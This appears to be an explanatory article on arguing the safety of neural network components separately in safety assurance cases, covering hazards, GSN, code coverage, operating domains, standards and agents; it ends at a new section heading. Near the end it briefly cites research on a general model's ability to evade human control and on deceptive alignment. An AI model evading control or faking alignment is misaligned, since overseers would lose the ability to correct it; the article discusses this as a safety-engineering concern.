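# Neural networks as separate components in safety assurance cases

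## What is a safety assurance case, and what is a neural network inside one?

A safety assurance case, or safety case, is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The developers of a driverless car or a railway signalling system write one, and regulators, customers and independent assessors read it to decide whether they agree. Some systems contain a neural network, which is software that gets its behaviour from examples instead of written rules. Developers usually argue for the network's safety in a separate branch of the case, because the established methods they use for the rest of the software depend on written rules.

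Assurance cases can also concern properties other than safety, such as security. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), which comes from a British network of safety engineers, defines an assurance case as a reasoned and compelling argument that a system, service or organisation will operate as intended. The same group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) says the contents include the system's boundary, the acceptance criteria, known deficiencies and the limits within which the case holds. The case should inform decisions to deploy, change or retire the system, so its owners must keep it up to date for as long as the system exists.

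### Hazards and safety requirements

A hazard is a condition of the whole system that can lead to an accident in certain surroundings. In *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, Hawkins, Habli and Kelly give two examples: a car's brakes releasing when they should not, and an aircraft giving no warning of a stall. Software contributes to hazards through the equipment it controls or monitors. Engineers identify the hazards and estimate how likely and severe the consequences of each would be. They then write safety requirements, which state what the system must do to reduce the risk to a tolerable level, and allocate these requirements to components.

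In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) work through an example of a component that finds stop signs in a car's camera images. If the car misses a sign, it may enter a junction at speed. The analysts first ask how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver, and how many signs the car will meet over that distance. The camera supplies many frames of each sign, so the software has several chances to detect it. The car also needs room to stop from its top speed on a bad road surface. From these factors the analysts derive a first requirement: the component shall correctly detect any stop sign on the planned path in 95% of the frames in which a sign stands within 80 metres.

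Two more requirements follow from other hazards. A car that brakes for a tree or an advertising board may be hit from behind, so the probability of a false detection must stay below 1% in each frame. A sign may apply only to vehicles leaving a motorway, so the component must locate each sign to within 1.2 metres.

The wording of such requirements matters because a detector that misses one sign in twenty completely could meet the 95% figure if it is an average over all frames, but not if it applies to each sign separately.

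### A small argument in Goal Structuring Notation

Authors can write a safety argument as ordinary prose, but long prose arguments are hard to follow and to check, and many authors draw a diagram instead. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a widely used way of doing so. Its main elements are goals (claims), strategies (the reasoning that connects a claim to its sub-claims), solutions (references to evidence), contexts, assumptions and justifications. Here is a small argument for the stop-sign detector, which adapts a pattern from Paterson and colleagues and adds some illustrative evidence:

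- **Goal:** The stop-sign detector satisfies its allocated safety requirements in the defined environment.
- **Context:** The list of the three requirements; the description of the roads, weather and light in which the car will drive.
- **Assumption:** The safety analysis of the whole car has identified the right requirements for the detector.
- **Strategy:** Argue first over the development of the detector, then over its deployment in the car.
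- **Sub-goal 1:** The trained detector satisfies the three requirements. *Evidence:* results of tests on images that the developers kept out of training.
- **Sub-goal 2:** The detector still satisfies them when it runs in the car. *Evidence:* results of trials with the complete vehicle.

In the diagram, a line with a solid arrowhead means "supported by" and a line with a hollow one means "in the context of". By drawing the two sub-goals under the top goal, the author asserts that if both are true, the top goal is true. No goal may support itself, either directly or through other goals. An item of evidence, such as a test report, is only a document. The claim it supports is written in the goal above it, and a reader can dispute whether the evidence is good enough to support that claim.

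An assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported, and it applies to everything beneath the element the author attaches it to. If the analysts forgot about hand-held stop signs at roadworks, both sub-goals could be true, with excellent test results, and the car would still be unsafe. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group points out that using GSN does not make an argument true. It lets a reader see clearly what the author asserts and on what basis. The group's guidance also asks authors to include evidence that counts against a claim, and either change the argument so that the claim survives the evidence or weaken the claim.

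### Evidence about the process and evidence about the product

A safety case uses two broad kinds of evidence. Process evidence shows that the developers worked rigorously, for instance by carrying out the planned reviews and having independent people check the results. Product evidence, such as test results or a mathematical proof that the program meets a requirement, concerns how the finished software behaves.

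It is hard to get enough product evidence for software. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010) explain in *Software safety* that hardware parts fail at random as they corrode and wear out, so engineers can estimate their failure rates from statistics and operating records. Software does not wear out, but fails when circumstances trigger a fault in its specification or design. Statistical testing before release can generally demonstrate failure rates of around one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 per hour. The target for software whose failure could contribute to the loss of an airliner is one in a billion per hour, and Habli and colleagues cite an estimate that testing to that level would take 114,155 years, or a billion hours.

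Developers therefore often rely on process evidence, arguing that the software deserves confidence because they followed a demanding method. Habli and colleagues see a large gap in this argument, since a good process does not necessarily lead to a good product. They cite software safety researcher John McDermid's assessment, which he did not consider conclusive, that the evidence does not support the assumption that stricter processes yield lower failure rates. They propose an explicit argument about the product that shows how the available evidence bears on each safety function. Process evidence still plays a supporting role, since a test result is more credible if competent, independent people produced it with reliable tools.

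### How engineers assure traditional software

People write traditional software from explicit requirements. Its assurance starts with refinement, in which engineers break a high-level requirement into more detailed ones, then turn those into a design and the design into code. Each version must keep the intent of the one above it.

Hawkins and colleagues describe an accident that shows how this can go wrong. On an Airbus A320, the spoilers and thrust reversers, which slow the aircraft after landing, must deploy only on the ground. In simplified form, the detailed requirements allowed the spoilers to deploy if each main landing gear carried more than 12 tons or if the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. The thrust reversers needed the first condition. At Warsaw in September 1993, a crew landed in heavy rain with the aircraft banked to the right to counter an expected crosswind, but the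 wind was actually a tailwind. Only one landing gear took weight, and its wheel slid over the water without spinning up. Neither condition held, so the software blocked the spoilers and thrust reversers, as its detailed requirements specified, and the pilots could not override it. The aircraft hit an embankment beyond the runway, and two of the 70 people aboard died.

Engineers keep the levels connected through traceability, a record of links that they can follow in both directions. NASA's *SWE-052*, a page of the US space agency's software engineering handbook, calls for links from higher-level requirements to software requirements, and from software requirements to hazards, design, code and tests. Engineers can follow the links forwards to find requirements that nobody has implemented or tested, and backwards to find "orphans", such as code that isn't linked to any requirement. The team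 then has to decide whether each orphan is necessary and, if it is, add the missing requirement.

People also review the requirements, design and code, and they test the program. Code coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. A simple measure is branch coverage, which requires every decision in the program to take each of its possible outcomes at least once. A stricter one, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), also requires the tests to show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome independently. NASA's *SWE-219* has an example in which a program applies an emergency brake if a sensor reading exceeds a threshold and an override switch is off. Three tests are enough:

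| Reading above threshold? | Override off? | Brake applied? |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes |
| no | yes | no |
| yes | no | no |

The first two rows differ only in the reading, and the brake's response changes. The first and third differ only in the switch. MC/DC needs only slightly fewer tests here than testing every combination would, but a decision with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations, and MC/DC may need as few as eleven tests.

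When no test has reached a piece of code, developers need to find out why. According to NASA, a test may be missing, the code may be dead (no requirement calls for it), or it may belong to a configuration that this system does not use. But covering all the code does not show that the requirements are correct. In the Warsaw accident, the mistake lay in the detailed requirements, so tests that the developers had derived from them could have covered all the code and passed.

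### The neural network and the code that runs it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters or weights. Its input is a list of numbers. A single high-definition video frame has over six million, although developers normally shrink the image first. The network processes the numbers in layers. Each layer typically computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and passes the results through a simple fixed function. The final output might be the corners of a box around an object and a label such as "stop sign". If the weights change, the same sequence of arithmetic computes a different function.

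Training is the process of setting the weights. In the most common form, supervised learning, developers collect $n$ examples $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$, where each $x_i$ is an input and each $y_i$ is the output that a person or another source has marked as correct. Paterson and colleagues treat the correct outputs as the product of an unknown function $f$, and training as the search for a function $h$ that approximates it. A loss function $\ell$ measures how far each output of the network is from the correct one, and an algorithm adjusts the weights $\theta$ in many small steps to reduce the average loss:

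$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(h_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Developers reduce the loss on the training examples so that the network will do well on inputs it has never processed, which they call generalisation. They keep some examples out of training to test for it. Nobody writes down how to recognise a stop sign. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the set of training examples as a learning component's specification, in place of the written functional specification that a traditional component has.

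The trained model is a description of the layers plus a file of weights. To run, it needs inference code, an ordinary program that reads an input, does the multiplications and additions, and returns the output. *Security and Safety Aspects of AI in Industry Applications* (2022) describes the execution of a network on hardware as "just another program", at least for safety, that can be analysed with well-understood methods. Engineers can write requirements for the inference code, trace them, review the code and measure its test coverage. Doing this well gives them good grounds to believe that the computer performs the network's arithmetic correctly, but it doesn't show whether that arithmetic recognises stop signs.

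The two are not completely independent, because the model has to move from one machine to another. According to *Efficient and Mathematically Robust Operations for Certified Neural Networks Inference* (2024), developers mainly train on clusters of specialised processors that differ greatly from the hardware in the finished product, where execution time has to be predictable. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) warns that converting the model for the new hardware may merge layers, store the weights with fewer digits or remove some weights, and that detection performance can suffer. It proposes verifying the converted model again on its target hardware. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) has a stricter aim, which is for the target to reproduce exactly the model's execution in the training software. Under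 either approach, test results from the training machine do not automatically apply to the product.

In a safety case, the neural network component usually includes the network itself and any processing that the designers assign to the component, such as the step that resizes each camera image.

### The operational design domain

Any claim about a component holds only under certain conditions. The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated range of conditions in which a system or component is meant to work. The National Academies give the example of a driving system for use only on freeways, in daytime and in good weather. In GSN, the ODD is part of the top goal's context. If the car drives into fog that the ODD excludes, the safety case does not cover the detector's behavior.

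For a neural network, the ODD also guides the selection, collection and preparation of data in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), since the examples should represent the conditions of use. Paterson and colleagues describe the surroundings of their stop-sign detector with six features. Rain and fog each have four levels, from none to high, and glare has four settings. Ambient light, damage to the sign and the share of the sign that is hidden have three each. That makes 1,728 combinations, without counting snow, dirt on the lens or unusual signs. Researchers are still working on how to determine whether an ODD is complete. A condition that nobody thought of when writing the ODD will probably be missing from both the training data and the tests.

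### Two meanings of "online"

Engineers use the word "online" in two senses. Sometimes it means only that a component is in operation, so "online monitoring" of a stop-sign detector means monitoring it while the car drives. In machine learning, it often means that a component keeps adjusting itself during use. For example, the National Academies mention "online adaptation" of a component's uncertainty estimates as conditions drift away from those of the training data. "Learning in use" is a less ambiguous term for when a network's own parameters keep changing during operation.

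A network can operate online without continuing to learn. Paterson and colleagues focus on off-line learning, in which training ends before the component enters service. The network's parameters then stay fixed, and engineers call it frozen. When they test a frozen network before release, they test the same function that will run in the car a year later. If the network learns in use, the car may end up running a function that they never tested.

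## Why is the neural network argued separately from the rest of the software?

When developers apply the usual software tracing, reviews and coverage tests to a neural network, most of the results concern the inference code, and few concern what the network has learned. Engineers therefore draw a boundary around the network and argue for its safety by other means. This also lets them keep applying the established standards outside the boundary. How good these reasons are depends on the system, and for some recent kinds of AI it is unclear where the boundary would go.

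### Data in place of a specification

Engineers assure traditional software by comparing its behaviour with its specification. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report by the British safety consultancy Adelard for the UK's nuclear regulator, points out that this assumes the specification gives the expected behaviour for every input. Nobody can write such a specification for a task like finding people in an image. Developers state the requirement only in general terms, and the training examples serve as the detailed specification.

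The network then has two specifications, the written requirement and the labelled training data, and they can disagree. For example, some labellers may mark a stop sign printed on an advertising board as a stop sign, while others do not. The written requirement forbids false detections, but the data are inconsistent about what counts as one. A reviewer who reads only the requirement will not find this problem. Adelard adds that some tasks involve so much judgement that an input may have no single correct output.

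The stop-sign detector's written requirements specify how often the output must be correct, but not what the correct output is for a given picture, so a tester needs a label from a person or another source to decide whether the detector has passed.

This reason applies mainly to tasks that people cannot reduce to rules. According to Adelard, if developers could determine the expected behaviour for all possible inputs, they could probably provide the function without AI. However, developers sometimes train a network to imitate a function that they already have in full, for instance to save memory. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report usually known as TR 5469, distinguishes models by whether a known scientific relationship connects their inputs and outputs. If one does, the model may be transparent and complete enough for engineers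 to show that it meets safety requirements, which is hard to do without such a theory.

### Tracing requirements to weights

An engineer can trace a requirement to particular lines of code in a traditional program, but not to particular weights in a trained network. No single weight in the stop-sign detector contains the 80-metre distance or the shape of an octagon. Training adjusts all the weights together, and each one can affect the outputs for many different images.

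Adelard uses an adapted "V" diagram to show which development steps are missing for the AI part. In the usual version, engineers work down one side from requirements to detailed design and code, then up the other through tests that correspond to each level. The AI part lacks the steps that derive detailed requirements and trace them into the implementation, so engineers cannot carry out many of the checks that depend on those steps.

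Mistakes in a neural network are also harder to repair. A programmer who finds a faulty line of code can change it and retest whatever depends on it. To correct a network, developers usually change the data or the training method and train again, which can alter the output for any input, including inputs the network previously got right. Adelard considers it infeasible to predict the effects of such a change except in the simplest models. Developers must therefore repeat all the tests after each correction.

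Some traceability is still possible at a coarser level. Developers can link a safety requirement to the data they collected for it, then to a training run and a set of test results. Paterson and colleagues' method, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), relies on such links. An assessor can follow them forwards and discover, for example, that a requirement covers fog but nobody collected foggy images. The check for orphans does not carry over to neural networks, because there is no established way to list everything a large network has learned to do and pick out the behaviour that no requirement calls for.

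### What code coverage shows about a network

A very small network is enough to show why coverage of the inference code says so little. Take the emergency brake from NASA's example, which should engage if a sensor reading exceeds a threshold and an override switch is off. Suppose developers replace the written rule with a single artificial neuron. Let $r = 1$ when the reading is above the threshold and $o = 1$ when the override is off, with both equal to 0 otherwise. The inference code computes

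$$s = w_1 r + w_2 o + b$$

and applies the brake if $s > 0$. With $w_1 = 1$, $w_2 = 1$ and $b = -1.5$, the neuron follows the rule exactly. But suppose that training ends with $w_1 = 1$, $w_2 = 0$ and $b = -0.5$:

| $r$ | $o$ | Should the brake engage? | $s$ | Does it engage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | yes | 0.5 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | no | −0.5 | no |
| 1 | 0 | no | 0.5 | yes |

The code contains one decision, whether $s$ is greater than zero, and the first two tests give it both outcomes. Both tests pass, and together they achieve full branch coverage and full MC/DC. Yet this network ignores the override switch. In the written program, the switch is a condition inside the decision, so MC/DC would have required the third test. In the network, the switch's influence depends on the weight $w_2$, and code coverage does not measure the values of weights.

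The inference code of a full-size network also consists largely of loops that multiply and add, with few decisions, so a handful of images may exercise nearly all of it. If developers replaced the stop-sign detector's weights with random numbers, the same images would probably give much the same code coverage.

Coverage is still worth measuring, because a fault in the inference code could corrupt the output of a good network. Adelard also mentions static analysis, which examines a program without running it and can prove that certain run-time errors will not occur. Researchers have tried to extend coverage to the network itself, for example by counting how many of its internal units the tests activate. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, judge that testing based mainly on such measures gives limited evidence about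 the system's safety.

Testers can also treat the network as a black box and check its outputs. In handwritten code, one test can often represent many inputs because, for example, every reading above a threshold takes the same path through the program. Adelard argues that a network's output may change irregularly between neighbouring inputs, so two passed tests do not show that everything between them is safe. Testing every input is impossible, because even for colour images of 100 by 100 pixels, with the usual 256 levels for each colour, the number of possible images is over 72,000 digits long.

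Developers can instead sample inputs at random and estimate a failure rate. This estimate is useful for judging average performance, but it is subject to the same limits as statistical testing of any software with a very low target failure rate. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, notes that using statistical techniques to evaluate safety-related software is controversial.

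### Errors that come from data and training

*Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) attributes errors in supervised learning to the assumptions built into the model, the type and quantity of the data, and noise. Developers may sample the training data badly, choose a training objective that neglects the safety limits, or leave important conditions out of validation. All of this can happen even when the code works as its programmers intended.

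Smith and colleagues give the example of a network that locates lane markings, whose training data includes no temporary or removed markings. At some roadworks, the network accurately measures the distance to a line that no longer applies, and the car drifts into the neighbouring lane. In another example, an unmanned aircraft has learned from rewards in training to avoid collisions. It banks left to avoid an aircraft approaching head-on, which is a good manoeuvre in many situations. But the rules of the air require both aircraft to turn right, and the other pilot does so. These examples show that an output can be accurate by the measure used in training and still be dangerous. Smith and colleagues constructed them to illustrate their categories, so they are not evidence of how often such failures occur.

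Adelard avoids the word "fault" for such errors because no engineer designed the behaviour that would contain the fault. A frozen network's failures are systematic in principle, so the same input in the same state should fail again. But engineers usually cannot describe the set of inputs that would cause a failure, so it is more practical to treat failures as random and estimate their rate. If glare hides a stop sign in one frame, though, it will probably hide it in the next few, so engineers cannot multiply the miss rates as though the frames were independent.

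Evidence from the development process is also weaker for a neural network. To justify a computer-based system in the UK nuclear industry, developers must show excellence in its production, and an independent assessment must examine its fitness for purpose. The argument from production is that each stage of a good process removes mistakes made in earlier stages. Adelard doubts that this works for most machine learning, because developers cannot trace their design intent into the model's behaviour and there is not yet a settled view of good practice.

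Traditional software can also fail without a coding error. In the Warsaw accident, the program followed requirements that were wrong. People could have read those requirements beforehand and questioned them, whereas reviewers of a dataset of a million images would have to notice that a certain kind of image is missing.

### Keeping established standards for everything else

The network is often a small part of the system. In the car that Paterson and colleagues describe, one step adjusts each camera image before it reaches the detector, a neural network. The detector's results go into a database that tracks nearby objects, and a decision component uses this database to control the brakes, accelerator and steering. The database has limited room, so its software must merge some objects and discard others. Programmers can write this software to explicit requirements and test it by the usual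 methods. Arguing the detector separately confines the problem of its missing specification to one branch of the safety case.

In aviation, the established guidance is DO-178C for airborne software and DO-254 for airborne electronic hardware. Arguing the neural network separately lets a developer keep using both documents for the rest of the system, including ordinary flight software and the computer that runs the network. When SAE International examined the matter in 2021, no published aviation standard covered the learned part, so the developer had to build a new argument for it but could avoid building one for the whole aircraft.

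Dividing the system can also move safety requirements from the network to conventional software. *A requirements model for AI algorithms in functional safety-critical systems* (Klüver, Greisbach and colleagues, 2024) describes designs in which a conventional monitor takes on the safety requirements of the AI component it supervises. The network's branch of the assurance case then has to establish much less. However, the monitor must recognise dangerous outputs. A program that rejects an impossible steering command is easy to write, but one that notices a missed stop sign may need a second way of finding stop signs.

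### Standards up to 2024

For a long time, developers dealt with these problems by keeping neural networks away from safety-critical decisions. In 2003, when the safety researchers Kurd and Kelly proposed criteria for neural network safety arguments, they wrote that networks in safety-critical applications were typically restricted to advisory roles. Some experiments went further. In the early 2000s, NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter with a neural network in its control system, partly so that the pilot could fly normally even if the aircraft lost some of its control surfaces. These were research flights over sparsely populated desert, with a pilot on board.

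IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, gave little guidance on AI. It sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels, of which level 1 is the least demanding. According to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from the chip maker Analog Devices, the standard's software part rates AI as "not recommended" above level 1 and makes no recommendation for or against it at level 1. Developers may still use a technique that is "not recommended" if they can justify it to the assessor. Klüver and colleagues report that engineers interpret the standard as advising against AI even for diagnostics, which has encouraged them to split systems into AI and non-AI parts. KAN, the German occupational safety commission, complained in its 2022 *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* that the standard had "no usable information"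 on the subject.

ISO 26262, the automotive industry's functional safety standard, assumes that developers write software from requirements. In 2018, Rick Salay and Krzysztof Czarnecki checked which of its software development requirements applied to machine learning and proposed new ones to fill the gaps. According to Smith and colleagues, Salay and Czarnecki considered two differences between machine learning and conventional software most important: people apply machine learning to problems that are hard or impossible to specify, and they often cannot interpret the internal logic of the resulting model.

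In aviation, the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE set up a joint group on AI. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) is the group's statement of concerns. It reviews existing standards for aerospace software, hardware and systems, assesses whether they are compatible with typical machine learning development, and outlines what a new standard would need to fill the gaps. The group still had to write that standard when the statement was published.

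TR 5469 followed in January 2024. When it appeared, mature functional safety standards did not deal with AI, and some of them explicitly forbade it. The report sorts AI technologies into three classes according to how far existing standards can apply:

- **Class I:** Developers can create and review the technology using existing functional safety standards.
- **Class II:** Existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional methods that give the technology the properties it needs.
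- **Class III:** Existing standards are not enough, and nobody can yet identify a sufficient set of additional methods.

TR 5469 assigns a class based on the technology and a separate "usage level" based on how the AI affects the system. A network that makes decisions within a safety function has more influence than one that only helps engineers design that function. The report combines the two scales into a rough overview of relative risk. For technologies that cannot comply directly with existing standards, it divides the AI system into three stages, from acquiring data to producing outputs, and explains how to derive acceptance criteria for each.

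The report also divides the AI component into a model, which contains the information needed for the task, and an algorithm, which uses the model to produce an output such as a prediction. Engineers can often treat the algorithm like other software under IEC 61508. This division resembles the one between a neural network's weights and its inference code.

Ladkin argues that the scheme does not fit adaptive flight control, such as the system on NASA's F-15. There, the model represents the state of the aircraft and its surroundings, and the network is in the controller that uses this information. If the controller is TR 5469's "algorithm", then the supposedly ordinary software contains the AI, produces commands instead of predictions, and directly affects safety. Ladkin calls the difference in outputs irreconcilable, although he acknowledges that TR 5469 gives prediction only as an example.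 One could also reply that the controller's trained weights are the model and the code that executes them is the algorithm. This is difficult to settle from TR 5469 because, as Ladkin points out, its definitions do not include "model" or "algorithm", although they do include a very broad entry for "AI model". His example shows that engineers can agree to separate the learned part and still disagree about which part that is.

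TR 5469 contains guidance but no requirements. Its successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, is to have three parts. The committee registered Part 1 (requirements) and Part 2 (guidance) as new projects in May 2024. Part 3 (examples) was a committee draft when voting on it closed on 11 April 2026. IEC 61508 may also change. KAN wrote in 2022 that the revision then under way did not provide for AI, but two years later Klüver and colleagues expected the next edition to be more open to it.

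### The objection that safety belongs to the whole system

A stop-sign detector becomes dangerous or safe through what a car does with its output. Supporters of separate arguments for neural networks accept this, though it may seem to undermine their approach. Paterson and colleagues stress that AMLAS concerns safety, as distinct from performance and reliability, and that a safety claim always depends on the system that contains the network, the network's role in it, the environment and the hazards. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (2025) also treats safety as a property of the whole system, and *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) builds its safety case around the whole system from the start.

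A team that argues for its network separately may show that the network is accurate but pay too little attention to how the other parts respond to it. On 18 March 2018, an experimental Uber car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road. In Ladkin's account, the car's sensors had detected her, but its classification of her changed rapidly and reset during the five seconds before the collision. Uber had disabled the automatic braking system installed by the manufacturer, Volvo, in favour of its own, which did not brake until a fraction of a second before impact. Tests of the classifier might have revealed the unstable labels, but not how the rest of the software reacted to them or that Volvo's braking system was off.

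The neural network can have its own branch of the argument within the vehicle's safety case. AMLAS ties this branch to the whole vehicle through the hazard analysis and the sub-goal on deployment, but these links are a safeguard only if the requirements are good. Paterson and colleagues recommend that system safety engineers and machine learning developers describe the environment together, so that neither group makes assumptions that would invalidate the case.

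Some hazards can arise even when every component meets its requirements. Even if a safety driver is alert and the network performs as promised, the driver still has to recognise that the car is about to do something dangerous and have enough time to stop it. Adelard warns that companies sometimes add a human supervisor as a "liability sink", someone who takes the blame for problems they could not easily have detected. It recommends analysing the whole system before concentrating on the AI component. Such hazards are therefore a good objection to a case that consists only of a network branch, but they are not a reason to mix the evidence about the weights with the evidence about the rest of the software.

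### End-to-end driving networks

The stop-sign example assumes that the car has a detector, but some driving systems have no recognisable one. In 2016, researchers at Nvidia trained a single network to steer a car directly from a front-facing camera's images. Such a network is called "end-to-end" because it covers the whole path from sensor data to a driving command or planned route, with no handwritten stages in between.

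Engineers could still draw a boundary around a network that did the work of the detector, the object database and the decision component. The camera's software, the inference code, the steering and brake electronics and perhaps a program that limits the commands would be outside it. But the network's branch of the safety case would have to address nearly every driving hazard, and the part that relied on established standards would cover little more than whether the equipment carried out the network's commands.

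The network's requirements would also be harder to write. Analysts can require a detector to find a stop sign within 80 metres, because "stop sign" is one of its outputs. An end-to-end network might output only a steering angle and a speed. Analysts could require the car to stop at the sign, but that requirement would apply to the whole car's behaviour over several seconds. If the car drives on, they cannot tell from the outputs alone whether the network failed to recognise the sign or recognised it and responded badly.

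To restore some structure, Zheng and colleagues propose that learned components should produce an explicit "symbolic world model", such as a map of objects with their positions and relationships, which other software can read and check. Along with the label "pedestrian", a detector would give its uncertainty, the time and place to which the detection applies, and the conditions under which it should be reliable. If these conditions did not hold, it would report "unknown". This would give designers back a boundary where they could set requirements, run tests and attach monitors.

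This means giving up a purely end-to-end design. It also leaves a difficult part of the problem inside the learned component, since a perception error will put false information in the world model. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty and sensor noise carry over, and that the link between physical observations and symbols is often incomplete in open environments. They therefore do not want other software to treat the world model as unquestionably true.

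### Foundation models and agents

A foundation model is a large network trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. Large language models are the best-known kind. An agent is a system that uses such a model to plan and carry out a series of steps, often with software tools and a memory of earlier steps. These systems make a separate argument for the network harder to justify because both the network's task and its surroundings may change.

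*Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts AI systems with the systems for which engineers developed safety cases. A traditional case relies on a well-specified boundary, a stable design and known ways of failing. Developers discover many of a generative model's capabilities only after training. The model's behaviour can change with the wording of a request, further training or access to a new tool. A company may also depend on a model that another company maintains and updates without notice. If the model changes after the safety case is complete, the evidence may concern a component that is no longer in use.

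Lee and colleagues want developers to update the assurance case as the system changes and to link its claims to current measurements. Their example is a government system for evaluating tenders, where mistakes can be serious but have little in common with those of a car entering a junction at speed. The case study cannot show that continually updated evidence would satisfy an assessor of a flight control system.

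Agents raise a further difficulty, which Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) call a "decomposition mismatch" in *Beyond Component Testing*. Traditional assurance builds claims about a system from evidence about its components, plus integration tests over a limited set of interactions, but agent failures often come from interactions among the planner, memory, tools, users and other agents. Suppose a maintenance agent correctly records that a valve is closed, and a technician opens it the next morning. The agent later retrieves the old note and plans a repair. The memory has returned exactly what it stored, and the plan would be sensible if the note were still true. A safety case with separate branches for the language model and the memory software might not cover this hazard.

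Mirto and colleagues review 262 papers, of which 105 mainly concern how agents behave and only 14 are about whether evidence remains valid over time. These counts show where researchers have worked and do not measure how often agents fail. The list of mismatches is the reviewers' interpretation, and their detailed case studies include invented defects. They regard component and integration testing as necessary, and argue for adding evidence about long sequences of actions to these tests.

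For some hazards, there may be no surrounding system from which to derive the network's requirements. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) distinguish "downstream" safety, which engineers assess in a particular context of use, from "upstream" safety, which concerns hazards such as a general model's ability to evade human control or explain how to make bombs. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) applies safety engineering methods to upstream hazards in a case study of deceptive alignment and of capabilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A developer who releases a general model cannot derive its requirements from a single use, such as stopping a car within a certain distance. The developer has to make claims about what the model can do across many possible uses, so the model itself is the main subject of the safety case.

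In their account of AMLAS, Paterson and colleagues write that they are "primarily concerned" with traditional machine learning components, such as image classifiers, rather than large language models. This limited scope does not rule out treating a language model as a component, and Zheng and colleagues describe how it could be done. They would let a foundation model interpret scenes or suggest plans, but not control the vehicle directly. A written contract would state the conditions the model needs and the properties its outputs should have. A monitor would watch the system in use, and a simpler, verified controller would take over if the monitor detected a violation. Their proposal is a research agenda that grew out of a seminar, and they have yet to show that these boundaries would hold in practice.

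### Where a separate branch still works

Arguing the network separately is most useful when the network is frozen and has one defined task in a system whose other software is written by hand. Examples are the stop-sign detector and a network that looks for anomalies in inspection images from a nuclear plant. People can say what the network's output means and check a sample of it, and the hazard analysis can set limits on its errors. These systems also have enough software outside the network to make the established standards worth keeping.

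A frozen network that controls an aircraft is a harder case because its output is a command, but engineers can simulate what the command does to the aircraft and write requirements for the result. If the network continues to learn in flight, they need a safety argument that covers every function it might learn. Adelard thinks showing that all possible changes are safe is probably infeasible in most cases, and mostly limits its analysis to networks that have finished training.

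For an end-to-end driving network, a separate branch of the safety argument shows which evidence concerns the learned behaviour but does little to reduce the work. The branch is more valuable if conventional software outside the network can prevent some hazards, for instance by braking for any large obstacle regardless of the network's command.

Developers can argue a language model in a separate branch of the assurance case if they fix its version, restrict it to a narrow task and have something else check each output before it takes effect. Adelard notes that many proposed uses of AI in the nuclear industry are in design and maintenance, where it may be more feasible to verify the output before anyone relies on it. An agent that chooses its own tools and acts without such checks is not separated from the rest of the system in this way, so its developers would have to argue about the behaviour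 of the whole system over long sequences of actions. Evidence about the language model alone could support only part of that argument.

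## Where is the boundary drawn, and which requirements cross it?

Engineers can draw the component boundary around a neural network in several places, and their choice determines which requirements the learned part has to meet and which fall to ordinary software. European aviation guidance draws it around a group of parts that includes at least one trained model and can also include conventional code. Analysts then have to turn requirements about roads and signs into scores that a developer can train towards, but a network can score well without meeting the original requirement.

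### What lies inside the component

In the car that Paterson and colleagues describe, ordinary code may even out the light levels in each camera image, remove sensor noise and shrink the image before it reaches the detector. A typical detector network then produces many candidate boxes, each with a label and a confidence value. Because such networks often detect the same sign several times, ordinary code then merges overlapping boxes, and it also discards those below a confidence threshold. The remaining boxes go to the object database.

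The narrowest boundary contains only the network. Its output is then a long list of candidate detections, to which the safety requirements for stop signs do not apply. Whether the car misses signs or brakes for trees depends partly on the confidence threshold, since a higher threshold removes false detections but also some real signs. If the threshold lies outside the boundary, the network's branch of the safety case cannot show that the requirements hold.

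If the boundary is wide enough to include the object database, the output is easy to interpret, for example "a stop sign 60 metres ahead". But the branch of the assurance case then contains a lot of software that engineers could assure by established methods. They can avoid this by drawing two lines. The outer line surrounds the component and shows where the requirements apply. The inner line separates the trained model from conventional code that people still write, trace and review in the usual way.

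Pre-processing needs the same care. If a camera has a 60-degree field of view and produces images 1,920 pixels wide, a stop sign 0.75 metres wide and 80 metres away is about 16 pixels wide in the image. If the code shrinks the image to 640 pixels wide, the sign is about five pixels wide. A programmer who changes the resizing step to save time could therefore prevent the network from meeting the 80-metre requirement, even though its weights stay the same.

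Requirements therefore cross the boundary in both directions:

| What crosses | Direction | Who must provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Images with the same resolution, colour order and light correction as in training | in | camera and pre-processing software |
| A steady frame rate and a time stamp on each frame | in | camera software |
| Enough memory and processor time | in | operating system and hardware |
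| Detections that are complete, correct and well located | out | neural network component |
| Tolerance of a stated number of wrong frames | out | object database and decision component |

The last row lists a requirement that the network's developers place on conventional software. It is easy to overlook, but their own argument depends on it.

### The AI/ML constituent in aviation

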